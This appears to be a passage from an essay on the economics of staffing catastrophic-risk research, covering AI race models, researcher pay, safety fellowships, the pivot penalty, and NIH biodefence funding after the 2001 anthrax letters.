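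Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its technology works without disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, it can choose a safety level of only 0.3, because anything higher would let the other team cut its own safety and overtake. The leader wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. If the teams are level, neither can take any precautions without letting the other overtake. The risk is much lower when the teams are less hostile. If each team thinks a rival's safe victory is half as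 good as its own, the team behind has less reason to gamble, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6.

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, which is not how research works. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability:

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

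The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 10. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state can greatly increase its chance of winning by giving up a little safety.

Their model also changes the advice about secrecy. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another. In the later model, states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. On balance, making capabilities public reduces the risk unless a small lead is very decisive. The two results are compatible, since the older model is the extreme case in which any lead decides the race. Not knowing a rival's progress can also do harm. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt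 to take the atomic bomb seriously, later said he would have done nothing for it if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a more recent model of two firms, which also suggests that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to hold back.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine how the number of competing firms affects the way each divides its limited resources between reaching AGI first and making it safe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push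 AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that quits would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

So cutting off firms' resources doesn't always reduce the danger. When there are few firms, giving each one more can make disaster less likely because they spend some of it on safety, but when there are many, it makes disaster more likely. A government can't easily tell which case an industry is in, because the number of firms at which the effect reverses depends on how valuable AGI would be and how likely it is to end in disaster.

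There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a two-player experiment in which players who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. The race was imaginary, and a real company that falls behind has to consider its shareholders, regulators and reputation. Still, the finding suggests watching the companies in second and third place most closely, while the model with a certain winner draws attention to how small the leader's advantage is.

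A race also changes the invented example. Suppose the firm loses two researcher-years instead of one for each researcher it moves out of development, because it also becomes less likely to win a valuable market. The firm that bears 8,000 of the harm then chooses about 76 risk researchers rather than 150, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 5% to 6.3%. Rules that bind every competitor could remove this extra loss, since none would fall behind the others. The firm would then return to 150 risk researchers, still far below 400.

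### Whether faster science is good on balance

Even when nobody is racing, the people who work on risks could be curing diseases instead. Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, counting long-run effects on both income and health. If he is anywhere near right, society loses a lot when scientists leave ordinary research to work on risks.

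But faster science could also make it easier to engineer a deadly virus. Clancy assumes that at some point biology will advance far enough for the yearly danger to rise sharply, and he calls the period after that the time of perils. He asks whether to speed up science in general, which would bring both the cures and the perils sooner. He concentrates on biology because universities still make most of its fundamental advances, while AI companies drive progress in AI.

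As long as civilisation survives, the benefits of science easily outweigh the risks. Science remains worthwhile unless the new dangers raise the expected death rate by more than about 0.15 percentage points a year. In a world of eight billion people, that is about 12 million deaths a year, compared with an official Covid death toll of about 7 million in total. Clancy finds that the best available forecasts are well below this break-even point.

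Those forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people debated the chances of various disasters. Half were specialists and half were superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events in the near future. The median specialist gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 4%. The two groups disagreed far more about extinction. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do.

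The share that risks should get depends on how likely extinction is. In one version of the model, anyone who accepts the specialists' forecasts and thinks the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare should not want faster science. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, faster science looks bad only if the future is worth an enormous amount. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Their record is a good reason to trust them about elections, but nobody has a record of predicting extinction. The specialists may also exaggerate the danger they have chosen to work on. Nobody seems likely to settle this disagreement soon, but vaccines and disease detection look worthwhile under both sets of forecasts.

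### Which inputs are guesses

γ is among the better-studied inputs, because economists can watch how people trade money against risk and leisure. Small differences still matter a great deal. In slides on whether to develop AI that would raise growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone, Jones (2025) finds that society should accept a 33% risk of death when γ is 1. When γ is 2 or 3, it should accept no more than about 2%. But if AI would also halve the ordinary death rate, a society with a γ of 3 should accept a risk of around 25%, because each person can die of cancer as well as of AI. A debate about γ can thus matter less than a guess about what AI will do for medicine.

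A fair amount of evidence also supports estimates of the value of a life, at least for small everyday risks. For example, economists look at how much extra pay people want for dangerous jobs. Using the same figure when everyone might die together is questionable, because it leaves out the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards.

Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe rest on much less evidence. In the invented example, halving the starting risk from 10% to 5% lowers the best number of risk researchers from 400 to about 234, and doubling it to 20% raises the number to about 664. A disagreement as large as the 140-fold gap between Clancy's forecasters could change the best number from zero to the entire field.

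In the example, a firm that bears only part of the cost never chooses more risk researchers than society would want, whatever the starting risk. A government can therefore be fairly confident that firms do too little, even if it doesn't know how much would be right. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which models the division of computing power, mentions a proposal to reserve at least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use, but none of the models here yields that particular share.

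The weakest input is how much good an additional risk researcher does. No measurements support Jones's assumption that a year's GDP would remove half the removable risk, or the 50 in the invented example's formula. Making risk work less effective can increase the best number of people to assign to it. If the 50 becomes 5, so that a few researchers achieve a lot, the best number is about 204, because most of the job is soon done. If it becomes 500, the best number is about 470, because the field needs many more people to make a difference. If it becomes 1,350 or more, the work achieves so little that nobody should do it.

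## Pay, prestige and training

A government can't assign scientists to risk research, at least in peacetime, even if it knows exactly how many it wants. Scientists mostly choose their own jobs, based on salary, what their colleagues admire, whether the problems are interesting and whether anyone will train them.

### Where the most able people go

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, argue that the most able people choose occupations in which a little more ability earns a lot more money, whatever the work does for everyone else. In their model, people either work for a wage or run a firm. A worker with ability A earns w × A, where w is the going wage, so twice the ability brings twice the income. The owner of a firm earns:

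profit = s × A × F(H) − w × H

Here s is the general state of technology, H is the labour the owner hires, and F(H) is what that labour produces, which rises more slowly as the firm grows. An able owner gets more out of each worker and therefore hires more of them. Suppose s and w are both 1 and F(H) is 2√H. The best firm size and the profit are then both A². Someone with an ability of 2 earns 2 as a worker or 4 as an owner, while someone with an ability of 3 earns 3 or 9, so the most able people gain the most from running firms.

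Jobs that let people spread their talent widely attract able people. A surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, but an inventor can sell a product to millions. Murphy and his co-authors add that able people look for large markets and for contracts that let them keep what they earn, and that employers tend to underpay work whose results are hard to measure. Risk work is less attractive in all these respects. An AI developer's improvement reaches everyone who uses the model, while a reactor inspector visits one plant at a time, and nobody can identify the accidents those visits prevented.

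The three economists worried mostly about rent seeking, or getting rich by taking wealth from others without creating any. Lavoisier, the great eighteenth-century French chemist, was mainly a tax collector. To test whether talented people choosing such work holds back an economy, the economists compared growth between 1970 and 1985 in 91 countries with the shares of college students taking engineering and law in 1970. They used engineering as a rough measure of productive work and law as a rough measure of rent seeking. An extra 10 percentage points of students in engineering, roughly double the average share, was associated with annual growth 0.5 points faster. The same increase in law was associated with annual growth 0.3 points slower, but that could easily have been chance.

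The results changed once Murphy and colleagues controlled for investment, schooling, government spending and coups. Neither law nor engineering then had a clear direct effect across the 91 countries. Among the 55 countries with more than 10,000 students, law had a significant negative effect, and engineering had a positive one that narrowly missed significance. This evidence is weak because it depends so much on the choice of countries. Murphy and colleagues admit that countries with many engineering students also invest more and educate more children, so perhaps these countries simply do many things right. Students may also choose engineering because they expect industry to grow. The test also counts every law student as a future rent seeker, although the person who drafts safety rules for a chemical plant is often a lawyer.

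The model doesn't include dangerous technologies. Other firms copy each improvement for free, so inventors earn less than their work is worth to society. But if a technology might cause a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people other than its inventors. Pay could therefore draw too few or too many people into development, depending on which effect is larger, and data on economic growth can't show which is.

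Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argues that every society has ambitious people and that the rules of the game steer them by determining which activities bring wealth, power and prestige. A Roman of high rank could respectably get rich from land, moneylending or public office. Cicero, an honest governor by Roman standards, made 2.2 million sesterces in the province of Cilicia, when 600,000 a year paid for a life of luxury. Commerce and industry carried a stigma, and Romans left much of both to former slaves. Baumol thinks this helps explain why Rome had sophisticated inventions that it barely used.

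He doesn't claim that his historical cases are conclusive, and they can't be, because ancient Rome and medieval Europe differed in many other ways. But his practical advice is sensible, because governments can change which activities pay, while they have little idea how to make people more enterprising. One of his examples is John Harrison, who was attracted more by a large government prize than by the prospect of profit when he built a clock accurate enough for ships to work out their longitude. The clock was partly a safety technology, since a ship that misjudges its position may hit rocks.

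Baumol also notes that when the rewards change, some people whose talents suited the old activity may drop out instead of switching to the new one, while people with different abilities become entrepreneurs for the first time. If a government paid accident investigators as much as reactor designers, it might get many applicants who had never wanted to design a reactor.

### Taking less pay for better work

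In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern measured how much salary biologists would give up for the freedom to pursue and publish their own research. He surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had several job offers. He compared the offers made to each person because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would distort a comparison between people. The jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less.

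The sample was small, and the offers may have differed in ways the survey didn't record. Later findings are more mixed. In another survey, scientists varied widely in the salary they said they would need from a company that restricted publishing. Some research-heavy jobs don't pay less.

It seems reasonable to extend Stern's result to people who want to prevent catastrophes, although his biologists gave up money for freedom. An employer can probably pay less when its staff believe in the work, so low salaries in risk work don't prove that the people are second-rate. But only people who already care about the danger will accept less pay for this reason, and they may be few and think alike.

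Willingness to accept lower pay for safety research also can't make up for a very large gap in pay. Suppose someone would accept 25% less to do this work. If a developer offers $400,000, a safety organisation can hire this person for $300,000. If the developer offers $1.5 million, the safety organisation must offer $1.125 million. Many people who develop risky technologies love their work too, and a frontier lab can give them fascinating problems and more computing power than any university.

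### From universities to companies

Top pay for AI researchers has risen much faster in industry than in universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links published papers to US census records of jobs and earnings for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The threshold for the best-paid 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, at 2015 prices, while in universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Very roughly, a top researcher who stayed at a university gave up half of the possible industry salary in 2001 and four-fifths in 2021, far more than the discount Stern found.

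Researchers left universities faster as the gap widened. The share of university AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, the share rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021, and after 2017 all the growth in their moves was to large, long-established firms. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

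Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Those who left ended up earning 63% more and publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group, though they took out many more patents. The comparison is a good one because both groups were willing to change jobs. The definition of industry is less helpful because it covers every employer outside higher education, so someone who left a university for a hospital or a safety non-profit would count as having gone to industry.

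The census data stop in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, calls that average the highest of any technology start-up in history. METR's top advertised salary, $503,000, is about a third of that amount. Shares can lose their value, and a typical researcher may get much less than the average, but OpenAI's staff also receive salaries. METR is asking its recruits to make a much bigger financial sacrifice than Stern's biologists did.

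Prestige and pay are hard to separate in this market, because companies use academic success to decide whom to hire. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists. Among those with doctorates, the share working in academia three years after graduation fell from about 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020, while the share at six big technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, rose from about 5% to 11%.

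The study then looked at about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. ICLR is a leading AI conference that publishes its referees' reports on both accepted and rejected papers. The study compared people whose papers were accepted with people of similar backgrounds whose papers had similar ratings but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Acceptance helped male students get into the big companies and female students get permanent-track university posts.

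A university that trains a student to do excellent AI research also helps that student get a job at Google. This may well apply to safety research too, because a paper on what happens inside a model demonstrates much the same skills as a paper on making the model faster. A doctoral place in AI safety therefore adds a safety researcher only if the graduate stays in the field.

Five years later, researchers who joined the big companies published 57% fewer papers than those who took permanent-track university posts. Miserocchi and colleagues calculate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result, although they warn that some people may have published unusually many papers beforehand to get hired. For risk work, the lost papers are a problem even when the researcher is still doing something useful, because regulators and independent scientists can't learn from a failure that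 a company has kept to itself.

Neither study separates safety research from development. Frontier labs employ many safety researchers, so some of those who left universities took up risk work. There they compete with developers for posts. The Indian Express, drawing on Reuters' account of Anthropic's draft prospectus, reports that safety research at the company competes with model development for skilled researchers, money and computing power. The company describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear, while new models bring in customers and revenue. A manager with one post to fill will find it much easier to explain what another developer would earn for the company than what a safety researcher would.

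### Many applicants, few supervisors

Higher pay alone would not solve AI safety's recruitment problem, because the field already turns away most of the young people who want to join it. Many of its research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet employers complain that they can't find staff.

MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, investigated this in late 2025 through 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leaders and funders. It found that the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision. They also rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, because professors tend to praise all their students. This puts talented applicants without the right contacts at a disadvantage.

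Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, each of whom can supervise three juniors at a time, and a junior needs four years to become independent. The field can then take on 75 juniors a year, whether 500 people apply or 5,000. If companies that build AI hire away 20 of the seniors, it can take on only 60 a year. A pay rise that keeps a senior researcher in the field also preserves three training places. Paying established researchers to move into the field could add supervisors faster than training new ones.

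The interviews provide only impressions, as MATS Research acknowledges, and few concerned governance. MATS also has a stake in the findings because it trains people and asks for donations, although the finding that juniors are plentiful is not especially convenient for a training programme.

Employers look for very different skills depending on the job. Frontier labs distinguish between researchers who test new safety ideas and engineers who build them into products without making the products worse. They mostly fill the engineering posts from their own staff, who already know the company's code, because a fellowship can't easily teach it. For governance posts, the interviewees wanted people who had worked in government. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how a rule gets made, and most of this is hard to learn from books. People who can run organisations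 and manage research are also in short supply, and few programmes train them.

AI may make the shortage of supervisors worse. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while beginners often accept it and produce programs that somebody has to rewrite. The organisations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. That would save supervisors' time, but a field that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of experienced people, unless AI systems can replace them too. These forecasts deserve some caution. When a reader asked how the predictions in a similar 2024 MATS report had turned out, the reply was that nobody had formally checked.

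### What graduates' jobs can show

Training programmes usually judge themselves by where their graduates work. The MATS fellowship reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded an organisation in the field. Several other technical and governance programmes also seem to place about 80%, although the data are poor. Since the 1970s, the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in US government offices for a year or two, and it has reported that a little under half stay in policy work afterwards.

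The 80% figure overstates the programme's effect, because a fellowship that accepts three in every hundred applicants chooses able, keen people, many of whom would have found a job in the field anyway. Suppose a programme has 30 fellows and 24 of them later work on AI safety. If 18 would have done so without it, the programme changed the careers of six people, or 20% of its fellows. A different programme might take 30 people who had never considered the subject and place 12 of them. If two of those 12 would have entered the field anyway, the programme changed ten careers, despite a placement rate of 40%.

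Even the six or ten may overstate the gain. When supervisors limit the number of posts, a fellow who gets a job may keep somebody else out of it. The employer probably gets a better researcher or a quicker hire, but the field doesn't grow. Placement rates can also understate the gain, because they don't count a graduate who returns to a development job and catches a dangerous fault there.

MATS argued in 2024 that its programme had made a considerable difference to its alumni. A convincing test would follow applicants who narrowly missed a place, as the ICLR study followed authors with similar ratings. A lottery among borderline applicants would be better still. Luck already plays a part in which of them are chosen, because staff with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. The test would be cheap, and funders who spend millions on fellowships should ask for it.

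### How foundations build a field and leave it

Arms control provides a longer record of what donors can do. In the early 1970s, most Americans who understood nuclear strategy worked for the government or for institutes that depended on it. The Ford Foundation gave grants to Harvard, Stanford, Cornell, MIT and other universities to set up or expand centres for arms control and international security. The centres offered fellowships for physicists to learn about policy and for political scientists to learn how weapons worked. In 1976 the Harvard centre started a journal, *International Security*, which gave young researchers a respectable place to publish. In the 1980s the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation added a lot more money.

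This looks like a success, though the foundations weren't the only influence. In one exceptional case, Ashton Carter, who trained as a theoretical physicist, worked at the Harvard centre in the 1980s, later ran it, and became US defence secretary in 2015. Some scientists would have turned to arms control without a grant, because the early 1980s were a frightening time in the Cold War. The donors' most useful contribution was probably to create posts in which a physicist could spend years on the subject without ruining an academic career.

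The MacArthur Foundation became the largest private funder of work on nuclear risks, giving roughly $15 million a year in the late 2010s. In some years this was close to half of all foundation money in the field. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a final round of grants. An outside evaluation had concluded that the foundation's strategy was unlikely to achieve its main goal, a large reduction in the material available for making nuclear weapons. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and other donors did not replace the lost funding.

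MacArthur may have been right that its strategy wasn't working, but a foundation that fails to reduce uranium stocks can still be paying for most of the people who would advise a government in a nuclear crisis. When the money stops, tenured professors can stay, while fellows on two-year grants have to find other work. The field loses newcomers first, and the full effect appears only when the professors retire. By then, a new donor would also have to pay to train people to supervise the next generation.

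AI safety training also depends on a few donors. MATS Research says it could not run its upcoming programmes or keep essential staff without donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Donors who want a field to survive a change in their strategy could endow permanent posts. Replacing MacArthur's $15 million a year would take an endowment of about $375 million, assuming a 4% annual payout.

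## Paying established researchers to change subject

A funder that can't wait for new graduates can try to recruit scientists who already work on something else. Its money may raise pay, draw people away from other subjects, or both. The people who move will at first know less about the new subject than about their old one.

### Why extra money raises pay

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts with simple arithmetic. If salaries were the only cost of research, then:

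spending = number of scientists × average pay

If the number of scientists can't change, doubling research spending doubles their pay and produces no more research. An employer with a new grant may not notice this, because it can hire scientists away from other employers, but employers can't all do so at once.

In practice the number of people changes a little. Economists measure this response by its elasticity, ε, the percentage by which the number rises when pay goes up by 1%. Doubling the budget then multiplies pay by 2^(1/(1+ε)) and the number of people by 2^(ε/(1+ε)).

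| Elasticity | Rise in pay | Rise in number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 12% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 15% | 74% |

For science as a whole, the short-run elasticity is probably low. Romer thinks students respond slowly partly because nobody tells them what they would earn. When his assistant applied to 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, none supplied salary figures for its graduates, while seven of ten business schools did so straight away. Foreigners respond faster. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of American science and engineering doctorates awarded each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 for US citizens and doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 for noncitizens. A government that needs more scientists quickly may therefore get more from issuing visas than from raising grants.

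Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for the effect on pay in American survey data. Between 1980 and 1984, during a military build-up, federal research spending rose by 11% relative to GDP. His estimates, which Romer reports, suggest that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. According to Postrel, in *Rerouting the pork barrel*, civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such rise.

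If everything in the research budget had become 5 or 6% more expensive, the 11% increase would have bought only about 5% more research. Pay rose less in other occupations than it did for physicists, and Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, a funder who expected 150 extra researcher-years would get between 100 and 115. But the build-up also paid for aircraft and missiles, whose manufacturers needed engineers too, so research money may not have caused the whole rise in pay.

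Higher pay also forces employers who get no public money to pay more for the same staff. Goolsbee argues that they do less research as a result. A funder of risk work might welcome this if those employers were developing something dangerous, but it can't choose whom it outbids, and its recruits may come from a laboratory that was working on a tuberculosis drug.

Risk work has the advantage of usually being a small part of a large field. Doubling AI safety staff would require only about 1,100 more people, and many developers already have some of the skills. The elasticity for a small branch like this can be much higher than for science as a whole. The obstacle is then how far people have to move from the subjects they know.

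### The price of a new topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. He looked at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which normally lets biomedical researchers propose their own projects but also invites applications on particular topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. The NIH set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each invitation in his study.

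Myers' method depends on who applies. Suppose scientists who already work close to a topic apply as often for $1 million as more distant scientists do for $4 million. The extra $3 million is then what it takes to make up for the additional distance. His statistical model makes this comparison for many topics at once and accounts for scientists' expectations of competition.

To measure distance, he compared the text of each invitation with the scientist's earlier publications, using a formula from the National Library of Medicine:

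similarity of a and b = sum over topics j of (weight of j in a × weight of j in b)

A topic's weight in a document rises with its prominence there and its rarity in the whole literature. If f is the share of all documents that mention the topic, each weight contains √(1/f), so the product of two papers' weights contains 1/f. Sharing a topic found in one document in 10,000 therefore adds 100 times as much similarity as sharing an equally prominent topic found in one document in 100. Two papers count as more similar if they are about the same obscure virus than if they both mention patients.

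The central estimate in Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* is that a scientist needs about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work. The summary of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the change of direction "qualitatively small". Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Typical next projects, within one standard deviation of the average in either direction, are all still in virology and range from testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys to finding a new way to track genetic changes in viruses.

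*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019), a summary for a wider audience, estimates that getting a scientist to change their work by 30% would cost roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant. Scientists often make such changes anyway, so they evidently have reasons besides money. For example, a distant topic may interest them, or they may have run out of good questions on their old one.

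The amount of money offered seems to matter much less than how close a scientist's work already is to the new topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. A funder might therefore do better to spend time finding the few hundred people who are nearly qualified than to offer everyone more money.

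Some features of the NIH make these prices a doubtful guide to other fields. Officials told Myers that they use the invitations to fill gaps in their portfolio. Scientists may have avoided those subjects for good reasons, which would make the price look too high. Members of Congress also ask for research on particular diseases, and they may favour those with more promising science, which would make the price look too low. Most grant money goes to the laboratory, not to the scientist, so the $4 million is not an estimate of the salary a safety organisation would have to offer.

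Text similarity can also miss what makes a move hard. A reactor designer who starts modelling accidents uses much the same physics and vocabulary as before, so this would count as a short move under the formula. The same designer would need to learn a lot about law and procedure to become an inspector.

Myers tested whether grants change research by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. Winners published more than losers and moved closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Many scientists apparently do the work while the grant lasts and then return to their old interests. The published paper is still fairly positive about targeted grants because they seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

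### The pivot penalty

People who change subject also tend to do less influential work afterwards. The economist Ryan Hill and his co-authors measured this "pivot penalty" in a study that *Nature* published in 2025. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that the study covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015.

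Hill and his co-authors measured a researcher's pivot by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the researcher's earlier papers. The pivot is 0 if the mix of journals is the same and 1 if there is no overlap. It is calculated as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of journals, treated as vectors. For example, a researcher who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally has a pivot of 0.5.

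A paper counted as a hit if it was among the most cited 5% in its field and year. About 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The decline appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown steeper over the decades. Patents showed a penalty for larger pivots too.

People who choose to change subject may differ from those who stay, perhaps because their old research was going badly. Hill and his co-authors therefore looked at events outside researchers' control. When a journal retracted a paper that other scientists had relied on, some of those scientists had to find new directions, and their later work also suffered.

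In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers from distant subjects to study the virus. Papers about it were cited far more than usual because so many people wanted to read them. But this demand did not make up for the newcomers' lack of expertise, and among these papers, those by authors from more distant subjects had less impact than those by authors from closer ones.

It is hard to tell how much of the penalty comes from worse research. Newcomers have fewer friends in the field, and referees or readers may ignore good work by someone they have never heard of. *Nature*'s editorial on the study treated the problem mainly as one of incentives and recognition. Some of the other results suggest a lack of expertise. Patents further from an inventor's earlier work were worth less on the market, and investors presumably care little about an inventor's academic friends. Papers with large pivots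 also combined earlier knowledge in ways that were less typical of the field, which could equally reflect originality or unfamiliarity with the field. Drafts with large pivots were less likely to reach a journal, but this fits both explanations because referees judge quality and reputation together. Inexperience and lack of recognition probably both contribute to the penalty, with inexperience contributing more in the first few years.

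Citations are a poor measure of risk work. A biologist who helps a company spot a dangerous DNA order may never publish anything about it. If hits were all that mattered, a hit on the new subject would have to be worth about 3.4 times as much as one on the old subject to justify the largest pivots. That is possible, since an adequate study of a neglected danger can easily be more useful than an excellent study of a crowded subject.

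### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. Congress responded by rapidly expanding safety research. Most of the civilian money for biodefence research went through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH. NIAID's biodefence funding rose from $53 million in 2001 to $1.4 billion in 2004, according to India Environment Portal's *Obsessive compulsive funding* (2005). That is a 26-fold increase in three years, less time than it usually takes to complete a doctorate.

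The programme did attract people. In a 2010 study of papers on anthrax and Ebola, Beatrice Dias and colleagues found more authors, more newcomers each year and more institutions after 2002. But authors also left the field faster than before, which didn't happen in a comparison group of scientists who studied an ordinary bacterium. The cost of each published paper rose to between two and five times what it had been. Some of the extra money went on new buildings and strict security rules, and some of the research may have gone into vaccines and tests that never appeared in journals. The rise in costs is therefore weak evidence that the scientists did poor work, but it does show that a budget can be a misleading measure of research.

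Many microbiologists thought that the programme was damaging their field. In March 2005, *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005) complained to the director of the NIH about the priority given to diseases such as anthrax and plague, which make very few people ill. Its 758 signers included the Nobel laureates Sidney Altman and Arthur Kornberg. By their count, the number of grants for work on model microbes unconnected with biodefence had fallen by 41% since 2001 (UCSF, 2005). Model microbes are harmless or well-understood species that biologists use to study how bacteria work in general. The signers wanted more money for basic research and for common killers such as tuberculosis.

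The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005) reports that they had all either served on two NIH panels that reviewed basic microbiology or received grants through those panels. They knew the subject very well and also stood to lose from a change in priorities. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that another 77 scientists, employed by the NIH itself, soon made similar criticisms, so the complaint wasn't confined to outsiders who wanted grants.

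NIAID replied within two weeks. Its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) argued that biodefence had not taken money from other research, because without it the NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003. The institute's director, Anthony Fauci, also argued that biodefence research would help against natural diseases. NIAID released its own figures showing that its support for basic microbiology had generally grown since 2000. Miller's *Biodefense spending by the numbers* compared the two sets of data and found no clear picture.

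Counting grants can't settle the dispute, because scientists can describe much the same work in different ways. Someone who studies how a harmless relative of anthrax forms spores might add a paragraph about anthrax and apply for biodefence money. The count would then show one fewer basic grant and one more biodefence grant, although little had changed in the laboratory. Competition for grants was also increasing in 2005 for reasons that had little to do with anthrax, because the NIH budget had doubled between 1998 and 2003 and then stayed roughly flat.

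Still, the reply about money didn't fully answer the complaint. Congress may well have given the NIH $1.5 billion that it would never have spent on tuberculosis, but it couldn't create more experienced bacteriologists. If a bacteriologist moved from tuberculosis to plague, tuberculosis research lost that person even though its budget stayed the same. Neither side published a count of the people who moved, which would have been far more useful than a count of grants.

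The more serious worry was that the expansion might increase the danger, because scientists who develop a vaccine against plague usually need to handle the bacterium that causes it. The number of American high-containment laboratories registered to work with the most dangerous agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, and by then nearly 15,000 people had permission to handle those agents. In 2004 three researchers at Boston University caught tularaemia, a potentially fatal disease, while working with what they thought was a harmless strain.

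In 2008 the FBI concluded that the letters had come from Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, one of the few people who could already handle such agents carried out the attack that led the government to train thousands more people to do so.

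Giving more people access to dangerous agents raises the risk of an attack. If each person with access had a one-in-a-million chance each year of using an agent to attack others, the chance of at least one attack in twenty years would be about 3% with 1,500 people and about 26% with 15,000. Nobody knows the true figure, and background checks should lower it. The extra researchers might also produce a vaccine that saves far more lives than an attack would take. But anyone designing a similar programme should ask how many of the new recruits need the dangerous material, since many can work on detectors, harmless strains or hospital planning.

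### How fast risk work can grow

The first recruits cost the least because their work is already close to the subject. Each additional recruit comes from a less related field, needs more money to move and is less productive at first. Microbiology was a favourable case because many bacteriologists could move to anthrax or plague without learning a new science. A programme that needs nuclear engineers to study AI, or AI researchers to study arms control, would probably grow more slowly.

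A funder can make it easier for researchers to change subject by defining the new subject broadly, so that they don't have to move as far from their own. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a wider call for countermeasures against many pathogens. More scientists could then find a topic near their own, but the NIH had less control over what they chose.

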